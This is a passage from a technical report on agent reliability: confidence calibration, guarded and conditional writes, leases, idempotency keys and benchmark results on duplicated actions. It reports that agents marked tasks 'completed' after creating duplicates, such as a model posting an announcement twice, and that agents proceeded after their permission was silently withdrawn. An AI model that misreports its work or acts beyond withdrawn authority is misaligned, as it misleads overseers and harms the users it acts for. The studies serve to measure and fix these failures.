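The researchers then checked how often models chose the option with the lower expected penalty when a mistake was penalized four times as heavily as handing over. With those penalties, a model should act only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice in 62.0 percent of cases. Stating the penalties raised this to 63.9 percent, and letting the model reason at length left it almost unchanged at 61.9 percent, but doing both raised it to 78.8 percent. Training the model to write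 out the calculation made its choices almost perfect. But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84 percent. Ordinary code can do the calculation, but it still needs a good estimate of the agent's accuracy.

### Stated confidence as an estimate of *p*

The simplest source for that estimate is the model itself, but untrained models are poor at judging when their actions will fail. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, had models propose changes to computer systems, such as deleting a file or restarting a job, and state their confidence. The information the models saw was often out of date. For models that never declined to act, carrying out the proposals directly was unsafe in 41.7 percent of cases, yet 87 percent of proposals had confidence in the top tenth of the scale.

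Researchers often evaluate such confidence by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with guessing scoring 0.5. The main models in this study, ShiftGuard, had four to eight billion parameters and scored close to 0.5. Two larger models did no better, at 0.49 and 0.53. Confidence could not help much here, because a change that is missing from a model's input gives it no basis for lowering its confidence.

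Models also overestimate their own work when nothing is hidden from them. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 and early 2026 to judge finished solutions to 100 programming tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 percent chance of success when the true rate was 35 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent when it was 22 percent. Asking the models to look for bugs before judging the solutions brought their estimates closer to the true rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked better.

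Confidence during a task is no more reliable. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks were 77 percent confident on average, but only 31 percent of the tasks succeeded. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such confidence figures can help rank cases but are not probabilities until someone corrects them against real results.

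Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model at each step for confidence that matched the task's final result. AUROC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Part of the gain reflected how far the model was into the task, since a predictor that knew only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. In a separate test with a live agent, the model learned mainly which tasks it was likely to fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

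For an outcome outside the agent's control, past records are a better source of *p* than the model's confidence. A shop can count how many of the charges still open after eight minutes later failed, and count large orders and new customers separately. Without records, the agent can still work out the threshold and judge whether the risk is clearly above or below it. A shop with a 40 percent threshold does not need an exact value of *p* to decide about a regular customer whose last fifty payments all settled.

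## Making a write fail when its premises have changed

Even if an agent rereads important facts just before it acts, they can still change before the action takes effect. A guard removes this risk for the facts it covers, because the service checks the condition as it makes the change.

### Check and use in one step

Security engineers call this kind of fault a time-of-check to time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. In a classic attack, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one, and the program overwrites the protected file. The remedy is to combine the check and the use into one atomic operation, which no other program can interrupt.

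For a stored value, the basic form of this remedy is compare-and-swap, which replaces the value only if it still equals the one the client read earlier. Many databases can do the same with a version number. Suppose an agent reads that data snapshot 12 has passed validation and that its record is at version 17. The agent decides to promote the snapshot, which makes it the copy that customers use. The harness then sends this command:

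```sql
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 12 AND version = 17;
```

If nobody has changed the record, the database promotes the snapshot and reports one changed row. If somebody has, the version is now 18, no row meets the condition, and the database reports zero changed rows. The harness has to check the row count, because databases do not treat zero changed rows as an error. Every other program that writes to the record must also raise the version number, or its changes will go unnoticed.

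Web services can use the same method through HTTP. A server sends a version tag, called an ETag, with a record, and the client returns it in an *If-Match* header with its write. If the tag no longer matches, the server rejects the write with error 412. The version of the HTTP standard edited by Fielding describes this as a way to stop one client from accidentally overwriting another's change. A related header, *If-None-Match*, can limit a write to creating a new record, so an agent saving a file cannot replace an existing one.

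The current standard requires a server to evaluate *If-Match* before it carries out the request, as Kistler (2025) noted on the HTTP working group's mailing list. But Strauss pointed out in the same discussion that a server may ignore the header for any record that has no ETag. The write then succeeds without the check, and the response looks the same as for a checked write. Developers can test for this by sending a write with a wrong tag to a record that doesn't matter. If the write succeeds, the service isn't checking the tag.

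Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, gives each object a *resourceVersion*. If a client sends a replacement for an object with an outdated version, the server returns error 409. On a busy object this can happen repeatedly, even if the other changes are to fields the client does not depend on. The Kubernetes documentation describes an alternative in which the client sends only its change and the values it expects in particular fields. The server applies the change if those fields match, even if others have changed.

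### A worker that wakes up late

Harnesses that run several workers often use a lock so that only one works on a task at a time. The lock is usually a lease, meaning that it expires after a set period, so a crashed worker cannot hold it forever.

Kleppmann (2016), in a critique of a locking algorithm called Redlock, explains how one worker can still overwrite another's work. The first worker obtains the lease, and its computer then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. A second worker obtains the lease and saves its changes to a file. The first worker then resumes without detecting the pause and saves its outdated version over the second worker's changes.

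Checking the lease just before writing does not solve the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. The write request can also arrive late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

The solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a worker obtains the lease. Each worker sends its token with every write, and the storage service keeps the highest token it has processed. If the first worker has token 33 and the second has 34, the service rejects a late write from the first worker once it has processed a write from the second. But if the late write arrives before the service has processed anything with token 34, the service accepts it. A new worker should therefore register its token with the storage service before it reads the file.

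*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an expired lease allows a scheduler to give the work to someone else but does not establish that the first worker has stopped. Agents also need longer leases than ordinary programs. In the system described in *Token Coherence* (2026), a write lease lasts 30 seconds by default, and a valid write can be lost because the lease runs out while the model is still generating it. In O'Shei's report, Claude Fable 5.2 took over four minutes to produce its first word, which is long enough to lose such a lease. The harness can renew a short lease while the model is working, which avoids the long wait after a crash that a longer lease would cause.

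A lock that only keeps two agents from running the same search doesn't need a fencing token. If the lock fails, the duplicate search costs a few cents, and Kleppmann considers a simple lock good enough for such cases. A fencing token can block only later writes. A worker may have sent an email before its lease expired, so *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) uses the token to block old workers but never as evidence that their earlier actions had no effect.

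### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces an October 2025 outage of DynamoDB, one of Amazon's main databases, to an old plan that arrived late. No language model was involved. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. A component called the Planner regularly produced new plans for which servers each DNS name should point to. Three copies of a second component, the Enactor, applied these plans independently, so that the system would keep working if one failed.

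Before an Enactor applied a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one applied before. It then worked through the list of DNS names, which normally took little time. On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor passed the check but ran into unusual delays and had to retry its updates for several names.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every name.
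3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the Northern Virginia region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check no longer reflected the facts.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the name was left with no addresses at all.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, no program could open a new connection to DynamoDB through that name. The automation could not repair the fault because the deletion had left every Enactor unable to apply another plan. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m., but other services that depend on DynamoDB had problems until the following afternoon.

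Each update was a database-style transaction, so two Enactors could not leave a mixture of their plans under one name. But the Enactors compared the plans' ages outside the transaction. If every update had carried the condition "only if this plan is newer than the current one", the old plan would have failed at the first name that already had a newer one. If the clean-up had not deleted a plan still in use, the name would have kept an old list of servers instead of an empty one. AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning it back on.

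Leases also caused trouble during the recovery. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease for each one, and many leases expired during the outage. The system had to renew so many at once that leases timed out before it could finish setting them up, which added work to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and all servers had leases again at 5:28 a.m.

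### Evidence from agents

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how often agents' tasks contain a gap between check and use. They started with 97 tasks from an existing test suite, covering banking, travel, office work and Slack. They removed tasks with a single tool call and tasks meant for testing a different kind of attack, and named the remaining 66 TOCTOU-Bench. They judged that in 56 of these, one call reads a fact that a later call relies on.

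Researchers tested three defences with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The first rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences of calls, but lowered the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second checked the agent's calls against a list of risky pairs. It detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the test suite's reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's own plans. The third merged two tools into one, so that the second call followed the first without waiting for the model. In the Slack tasks, this cut the gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

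With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the gap shrank by 95 percent. The drop in vulnerable runs, from about eight to five on 66 tasks, could be chance. The test counts places where a change could do harm, but does not measure how often such changes occur. Merging tools is the most promising of the three defences, but it suits only decisions that ordinary code can make, such as paying a bill if the balance is high enough. Even then, another program can change the balance in the remaining 0.07 seconds.

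Agents that use a web browser have a longer gap between reading and acting, and the page keeps changing while the model thinks. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Some pages changed their layout, for example by showing a subscription pop-up where the agent was about to click. Others changed a value, such as a ticket price that rose from $500 to $700 when the user had set a limit of $600. In the third group, something expired, such as a one-time password.

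Seven of the ten agents clicked by screen position and failed all the layout tests. The other three selected a button by its identity in the page's code and passed those tests. All ten failed every test with a changed value or an expired code, because the intended button was still there but pressing it was no longer the right action.

Jiang and colleagues then added a defence to one of the agents that had failed every case. While the model plans, software records changes to the page's content and layout. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. Over ten runs of each case, the defence prevented every failure and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the agent in the prompt to watch for page changes made no difference.

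A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check and the click. If the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 15 seconds, an attacker who picks the best moment for a change will hit this gap in at most 0.13/5, or 2.6 percent, of attempts. In practice, two attack strategies tried 1,000 times each succeeded 2 and 3 times.

The defence also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, and the tests did not measure how often it interrupts an agent unnecessarily. It cannot detect a price that has changed on the shop's server but not yet on the page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, which would close the 0.13-second gap. To enforce the price limit, the shop's server would have to accept an order that is valid only up to $600.

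### Which condition to check

A guard that reacts to every change can stop an agent from getting anything done. In the snapshot example, the version rises from 17 to 18 whether the validation result changes to "failed" or somebody adds an audit note. Only the first change makes the promotion unsafe. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) therefore proposes judging a guard by both the rate at which it lets invalid actions through and the rate at which it allows valid ones.

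Zheng and colleagues compared guards in this way in ShiftGuard, the study whose models were so confident about unsafe changes. It covers sixteen operations, from restarting a job to revoking a user's role, each with harmful and harmless versions of the same kind of change. The researchers ran the operations on a real PostgreSQL database and made a second program change the data exactly between the agent's read and its write. A global guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed, and a version guard blocks it if the record has changed. A predicate guard instead checks the facts that make the action safe. For the snapshot, its condition would be:

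```sql
WHERE id = 12 AND validation = 'PASSED' AND promoted = false
  AND policy = 'ALLOWED' AND integrity = 'OK'
```

The table shows the results for scripted actions. A safe completion includes cases in which the other program had already produced the desired result.

| Guard | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
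| Version | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The 80 percent figure reflects the test's design, in which four out of five harmless changes affected the record itself. In a separate test with random timing and sixteen busy programs, the version guard unnecessarily blocked 4.8 percent of all attempts when few of the other programs' changes were harmless, and 45.5 percent when most were. Each guard took a fraction of a millisecond, so speed is no reason to prefer one over another.

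Zheng and colleagues also tested an ordinary check, run as a separate step just before the write. When the change fell between the check and the write, 45.5 percent of writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. When the change was timed randomly, at most 0.2 percent were unsafe. For a service that does not support conditional writes, a separate check is therefore much better than nothing, except against an attacker who can choose when the change happens.

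The predicate guard depends on a complete list of conditions. The researchers devised five hazards that its list did not cover, and it missed all five in every trial. In three of them, the problem was visible in the record itself: an approval had expired, a newer snapshot was already in use, or another program had begun to replace the same password. The global and version guards stopped these three because the record had changed. None of the guards stopped the other two, in which the problem was in a different table. In one, a new job had started to use a file that the agent was about to delete. In the other, no computing capacity was left for a job that the agent wanted to expand.

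A version guard is the safer default for rare, irreversible actions whose conditions nobody has fully written down, since an unnecessary block only makes the agent check again. A predicate guard suits records that change often and routine actions with a few well-understood conditions. Developers can also combine the two by checking the version of a small record that holds only the relevant facts.

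### Keeping the version number away from the model

A version guard can fail if the model supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues asked three small models to include, in each proposed action, the version number they had seen. Unsafe writes followed 4.9 percent of decisions when the database used those numbers, and none when it used the number the harness had recorded at the time of the read.

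The models sometimes wrote a different version number from the one they had seen. Suppose the record is at version 17 and the model writes 18, perhaps because it expects its own change to raise the number. If another program then marks the validation as failed, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the promotion goes through. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7 percent of its proposals, and 14.7 percent of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always copied the number correctly, and at most 1.1 percent of their decisions led to unsafe writes.

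All of these models have roughly three to eight billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so frontier models would probably make far fewer copying errors. Even so, there is no reason to have the model copy the version number when the harness can easily attach it. The harness has to use the version from the read on which the model based its decision. If it instead fetches and attaches the latest version just before the write, the write will always pass the check, however much has changed since that read.

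The same mistake can happen after a rejection. http.dev's *if match* page explains that after a 412 error, a client should fetch the record again, reapply its change to the current version, and send the result with the new tag. For an agent, reapplying the change means deciding again based on the current record. If the harness just resends the old write with the new tag, the guard delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it.

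The information an agent receives about a rejection affects what it does next. Zheng and colleagues showed four small models 1,839 rejected actions that were no longer safe. When the message mentioned only a version change and the model then read from a lagging replica, it retried the action in 48.2 percent of cases. When the model got current data instead, the rate fell to 26.6 percent. It was 5.2 percent when the message described the cause as a failed precondition and included the current data, and 1.6 percent when the message also named the exact condition and its value. A message such as "not promoted: validation is now FAILED" is therefore much more useful than "version conflict".

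### Conditions in other tables and systems

The hazard with the deleted file shows how hard it is to guard a condition outside the record. Zheng and colleagues first extended the command to also search the table of jobs that use the file. This worked if the new job had finished registering before the deletion began, but when the two overlapped, the deletion went through in all 100 trials. The deletion had to wait for the other program to finish with the file's record, but its view of the jobs table could date from before the wait.

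The solution was to make both programs lock the file's record before doing anything else, and to make the deletion search the second table only after it held the lock. No unsafe deletions occurred in 100 trials, and the median time rose from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds. The lock lasts only for the check and the write, because if an agent held it while thinking, every other program that needed the record would wait for minutes.

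Permissions are harder to guard because they are often stored in a different system, which a database transaction cannot lock. When the test software checked permissions with an authorisation service and then wrote to the database, 9.1 percent of writes were unsafe because somebody had withdrawn the permission between the check and the write.

Agents rarely notice on their own that a permission has been withdrawn. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports tests of five models, including Claude Fable, on tasks with a clearly stated permission rule. When the permission changed without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change with their own tools. In another test, a guard built into LangChain, a common framework for agents, blocked 28 writes that the ordinary version carried out without permission. The model could not have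 prevented these writes, because the permission changed after its last turn.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also proposes a way to connect the two systems. The authorisation service issues a reservation that covers one exact action, works only once and soon expires. By doing so, it commits to keeping the permission in force for a short time. The system that makes the change accepts the write only with a valid reservation, and uses up the reservation in the same step.

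### Rechecking only the affected premises

An agent's decision may depend on facts from many sources, and starting over whenever one of them changes can waste half an hour of work. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents ATR, a system that records which decisions depend on which facts. When a fact changes, ATR rechecks only the conditions that depend on it.

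In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for a person to approve it. The refund has five premises: the customer received the order, the product is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, the amount is within the agent's £100 limit, and the agent is authorised to give refunds. Developers write each premise as a condition that code can check, because ATR does not accept the model's free-form reasoning as a justification. While the agent waits, any of the following changes would trigger a version guard, but ATR treats them differently.

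| Change while the agent waits | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls from £100 to £90 | Keep the refund |
| Somebody corrects the record to show no defect | Send the case back to the agent for a new plan |
| The limit falls from £100 to £50 | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block the refund |

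The researchers tested fifteen such changes across refunds, computer maintenance and purchasing, for a total of 210,000 runs. Without any check, the software carried out all 126,000 actions that were no longer justified. A version guard stopped these but also sent back all 84,000 that were still justified. ATR made neither mistake. This mainly shows that ATR works as designed, because the rules it applied also defined the correct answers, and no language model took part.

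ATR was also faster than rechecking every premise. With 4,093 recorded facts, it took 9.3 microseconds, compared with 2.6 milliseconds for a full check. Both times are negligible next to the time a model needs for one step, but the difference matters more when checking each condition requires a call to another company's service. In a test with saved and resumed tasks, ATR checked an average of 0.6 conditions per change, while the full check averaged 6.0.

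A fact can still change between ATR's check and the refund, so the final write needs a guard that covers every system involved. Lyu and colleagues tested this by lowering the refund limit, stored in a policy record separate from the order, between the check and the refund. A guard that checked only the order's version let all 100 refunds through, while one that checked the versions of both the order and the policy rejected all 100.

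*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that version checks ensure that agents' changes have the same result as if the agents had taken turns, provided that each agent records everything it relied on and that each check and write form one atomic step. Databases can supply the atomic step. Recording everything the agent relied on is harder, because anything in a model's context may have influenced its decision, and the model cannot reliably list what did.

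Lyu and colleagues deleted the record's only link between a critical fact and the action in 1, 5 and 10 percent of cases. ATR then allowed 0.95, 5.05 and 9.97 percent of the unsafe actions, so nearly every missing link let an unsafe action through. ATR can instead link a decision to every fact in the model's context, which causes more rechecks but leaves no link out. That does not help if the developers forgot to specify a condition. For example, if they never wrote down that the customer must return the product before getting a refund, ATR will approve the refund without the return.

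## Retrying a write when nobody knows whether it happened

A guard determines whether a write takes effect, but the agent learns the result only if a response arrives. Suppose an agent charges a customer $80 and the call times out. There are three possible explanations:

- The request never reached the payment service, so the customer has paid nothing.
- The service charged the card, but the network lost its response.
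- The request is still in flight, for example in a queue, and the service may charge the card after the agent has stopped waiting.

The agent should resend the request in the first case but not in the other two, and the timeout looks the same in all three. An error message can be just as ambiguous. When a server returns the general error code 500, it may have failed after making the charge. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat the outcome of such a request as unknown.

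A system can easily ensure that an action happens at most once, by never repeating the request, or at least once, by repeating it until a confirmation arrives. Ensuring that it happens exactly once is harder, according to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*. AWS's software for long-running programs offers the two easier options. It repeats an interrupted step by default, but for steps such as charging a card, AWS recommends running the step at most once, with retries switched off. This prevents a double charge, but the customer may not be charged at all.

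### The LIMBO experiments

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle these cases in LIMBO, an environment that simulates six services: social media, card billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out twelve kinds of office task, such as announcing a product release on two platforms and emailing a summary. In each faulty run, LIMBO applies one of twelve faults to one of the agent's writes. A hidden ledger records every effect that occurs. A duplicate counts even if the agent later undoes it, because a customer refunded for a double charge still paid twice at first.

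Li ran nine models through a total of 25,930 episodes in September 2026. The table shows how often the six frontier models created a duplicate under four of the faults.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What really happens | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The service carries out the write immediately | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Error 500 | The service carries out the write immediately | 8% |
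| Late request | Timeout | The service carries out the write 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| Double delivery | Success | The network delivers the request twice and the service carries out both copies | 74% |

Frontier models handled the lost acknowledgement well because they nearly always did a read-back, checking after the write whether it had taken effect. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18 percent of these episodes and in 47 percent of those with a misleading error. When the write had never happened, the models almost always completed the task, so they were not avoiding duplicates by giving up.

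Checking before retrying does not prevent a duplicate when the first request is still pending. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find the announcement and published it again. The first request then took effect, and the model reported the task as completed although two announcements were online. GPT-6 Astra faced the same fault but asked a human operator, and only one post was published. It was the most cautious model with late requests, creating duplicates in 25 percent of episodes, while Grok 4.7 did so in 72 percent.

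Delivering a write twice causes no error, so the model gets no signal that something went wrong. Eight of the nine models had a duplicate rate of 74 or 75 percent, which suggests that the rate mainly reflects how many writes in the test lacked protection against duplicates.

Agents finished with the status "completed" in 90 percent of the episodes where they had created a duplicate, and in 80 percent they also listed no operation as uncertain. Some of these reports are understandable, since agents get no warning of double delivery. But a person who relied on the final report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

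### Why a read-back cannot settle every case

Li proves that reading alone cannot solve the problem of late requests. The proof uses a write that creates something new each time it is carried out, and that times out at *t*. In world A the service never carries it out, and in world B the service does so at *t* + *δ*. The proof applies to any policy that acts only on what it observes and always completes the task in world A by *t* + *T*.

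1. In world A, the policy can complete the task only by sending the write again, so it does this by *t* + *T*.
2. In world B, no read can show the original write before *t* + *δ*. If *δ* is greater than *T*, the policy has observed exactly the same things in both worlds up to its second request.
3. The policy therefore also sends the write again in world B. The original takes effect as well, and there is a duplicate.

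Li's version of the condition adds the lag of the read to *T*, although the proof works without it. A policy that never resends the write avoids the duplicate but fails to complete the task in world A.

A common remedy is to check whether a write happened before repeating it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a layer around an agent's tools that does this after an unclear response. The check returns "true", "false" or "unknown", and the layer repeats the write only after "false". This reduced duplicates in the paper's simulation. But even a correct "false" shows only that the write has not taken effect yet, and it could still do so later. When Li tried a layer of this kind, the share of episodes in which GPT-6 Sol did everything exactly once went from 79 to 78 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77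 percent.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a stricter rule: a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that a repeat will have no second effect, or if evidence shows that the original attempt ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. A payment service could supply such evidence by distinguishing "failed" from "still processing". A list of recent charges is not enough, because it omits both failed requests and those still processing.

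### Why a lagging read-back did worse than none

Frontier models duplicated 28 percent of writes that they could check through a current source and 31 percent of those they could check only through a lagging one, but only 13 percent of those they had no way to check. These percentages are for writes that have a new effect each time they run, and cover lost acknowledgements, misleading errors, late requests and interrupted batches.

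When the agents had no way to check whether a write had happened, they asked the operator in 87 percent of episodes, and the operator resolved the uncertainty. When they could check, they usually did, and they took an empty result to mean that the write had not happened. If the original request was merely late, lagging and current sources led to similar scores, because neither could show a write that had not happened yet. The lag mattered much more when the write had happened but the acknowledgement was lost. In those cases, agents that checked first created duplicates 13.4 percent of the time with a lagging source and 0.8 percent of the time with a current one.

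Many agents knew about the lag and waited, but they started counting when the request timed out, which could be before the service had acted on it. Suppose an email service takes 120 seconds to show a sent message, and the agent's request times out after 30 seconds. The agent waits another 120 seconds and checks at second 150. If the service sent the message at second 90, it will not appear until second 210. In LIMBO, 123 agents waited at least a minute before they repeated a late request, and all 123 created a duplicate.

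Only one platform in LIMBO gives the agent no way to read back its writes, so the 13 percent figure is based on a narrow case. The figure also depends on the agent having an operator to ask, since removing a lagging search tool would not help an agent that guesses instead of asking.

### How long to wait

If a service guarantees that it carries out or drops every request within a known time, the agent can wait for that time plus the maximum read lag, then check whether the write happened. If the limit is two minutes and the read lags by up to two minutes, a check four minutes after the request is conclusive.

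Li tested this with software that held back each repeated write until a set time had passed, then read the data back. In one version, every late request took 90 seconds. In the other, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with many short delays and a long tail. The table gives the results for four models, with simulated times averaged per episode.

| Remedy | Duplicates, 90-second delay | Duplicates, long-tailed delay | Episode time, long-tailed delay |
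|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 66% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 57% | 58% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 1% | 33% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 16% | 49.9 minutes |
| Idempotency keys on every write | 9% | 8% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting worked very well, even better than keys, when the delay was short and the software waited long enough. With the long-tailed delay, an hour was enough in only 82 percent of cases. In the other 18 percent, every agent that resent the write created a duplicate. A wait of just over two hours would have covered every delay in the simulation, but few real services publish such a limit, so an agent cannot know that it has waited long enough.

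### One key for every attempt

An idempotency key is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the service carries out the request at most once, even if the client repeats it. Suppose the agent sends the $80 charge with key *k*, gets a timeout and sends it again with the same key. If the service has already made the charge, it returns the original result. If the first request is still in flight, the service acts only on whichever copy arrives first.

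Li's second proposition is that a request takes effect exactly once if the client repeats it with the same key until the service acknowledges it. The service must carry out the request for each key at most once, return the original outcome for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. In the proof, at most one copy takes effect because all copies carry the same key, including any that arrive late or twice, and at least one does because the client keeps sending the request until the service acknowledges it.

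LIMBO's services at first accepted keys for only two of the eleven kinds of write that could create duplicates. When Li extended keys to all eleven and changed nothing else, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. It fell from 61 to 9 percent for late requests and from 74 to 7 percent for double delivery. Agents attached keys in 98 percent of faulty episodes without being told to. Adding a layer that supplied missing keys raised exactly-once success to 99 percent.

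The remaining duplicates came from inconsistent use of keys. Agents repeated a late request with its original key 432 times, and none created a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68 percent of the repeats created a duplicate. In two more cases the agent made up a new key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created duplicates.

A model can also choose the wrong key. In RetryBench, Liu and colleagues asked models to make a single decision after a timeout and explained in the prompt how keys protect a retry. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials, used the invalid one in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna used the valid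 one in 39 trials. Two related models, Sol and Terra, always chose correctly. The extra key is artificial, but a tool log could easily contain another request's key.

The harness should therefore create the key, save it and attach it to every attempt. It should create a new key for each intended write instead of computing one from the request alone. Mansoor and colleagues derive the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time period. If the period is an hour and a user wants two identical $20 gift cards in that hour, both purchases get the same key and the service sells only one. If the harness recomputes the key for a retry just after the hour ends, the retry gets a different key and can duplicate the first purchase.

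### What real services promise about keys

LIMBO's keys do not expire during an episode, but many real keys do. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2. Chargebee, a billing company, keeps them for only 30 minutes (*Idempotent requests*), which is less time than many agent tasks take. Once a service has deleted a key, it can treat a retry as a new request. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises clients to find out what happened instead of retrying with either the old key or a new one.

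Retries can also fail to reveal the outcome. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the first version of the API saves the first response for each key, including a 500 error, and returns it for every retry. If that response is an error, an agent following Li's policy of repeating a request until an acknowledgement arrives would get the same error until the key expired. The retries would not cause a second charge, but the agent still would not know whether the first one had happened.

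*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes common rules for keys on the web. If a client repeats a request while the original is still running, the server should return error 409. The client should then wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation. If the client reuses a key with different content, the server should return error 422. The proposal reached its eighth numbered version on 22 October 2026 and is still a draft. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client cannot assume an unfamiliar server will honour a key. Some servers ignore it, and the agent's second request then creates a duplicate.

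### When duplicates stop but the outcome stays unknown

In LIMBO, the faults occur between the agent and the service. The agent's own software can also crash, and after a restart it may have no record of what it sent. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested such crashes along with lost responses and other faults. It replayed 96 saved model responses through different versions of a harness, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux.

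The full version of the harness saved a record of each action before sending it, attached a fixed key, and checked with the receiving system after a failure whether the action had happened. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions repeated one in 117 trials. Xu then switched off only the check after a crash. The harness still caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where it crashed after the action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened.

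In both studies, a fixed key prevents duplicates if the service honours it. They differ on whether the key also lets the client find out what happened. In Li's policy, the client sends the request again and the service replies with the original result. Without the check, Xu's harness treated an unfinished action as ambiguous and stopped there. A key makes resending safe, but the harness must still resend the request to learn the result, and after a crash it can do so only if it saved the key and the request beforehand.

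Xu's harness had an easier task than LIMBO's agents, because in those 100 trials the action had already taken effect when the harness checked. The trials therefore do not show that the check would work while a request is still pending. Xu tested one harness with a simulated receiving system and reused 24 invented cases many times, so the counts are much less precise than the number of trials suggests.

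The experiment also shows that a guard can sometimes prevent duplicates as a key would. When Xu suppressed or delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated an effect in 66 of 100 trials. The other 34 trials all involved changing the status of a case, which the receiving system allowed only from a particular earlier status. The first request changed the status, so the second one failed. This rejection prevents the duplicate, but the agent cannot tell from it whether its own first request or another program made the change.

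Keeping all these records slowed the harness on Linux to 42 actions per second, compared with 319 for the simplest version. That is still far faster than a language model can propose actions. A greater drawback was that the harness did not mark an action as complete unless it could save evidence of it. When Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) takes a similar approach in software for running agents. The software saves the intended action before it contacts a service and later marks it as committed, failed or unknown. If the software crashes when the request may already have been sent, the action stays unknown until the service supplies a receipt or other proof. The software never treats a missing response as evidence that nothing happened, and it does not repeat the action on its own.

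### How far LIMBO's figures carry over

Each task in LIMBO ends with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, which users rarely write. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, the rate of duplicates from late requests rose from 58 to 71 percent. For faults that a read-back can resolve, the rate rose from 12 to 22 percent, mostly because of the weaker models. The main results therefore probably understate how often agents duplicate actions under ordinary instructions.

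The simulated operator can inspect the true outcome and replies after 15 simulated minutes, by which time a request delayed by 90 seconds has taken effect. A real colleague may see only the same lagging list as the agent. When Li made the operator unresponsive, agents created duplicates in 26 percent of matched episodes, compared with 28 percent when the operator replied, so an unanswered question did not usually lead them to guess.

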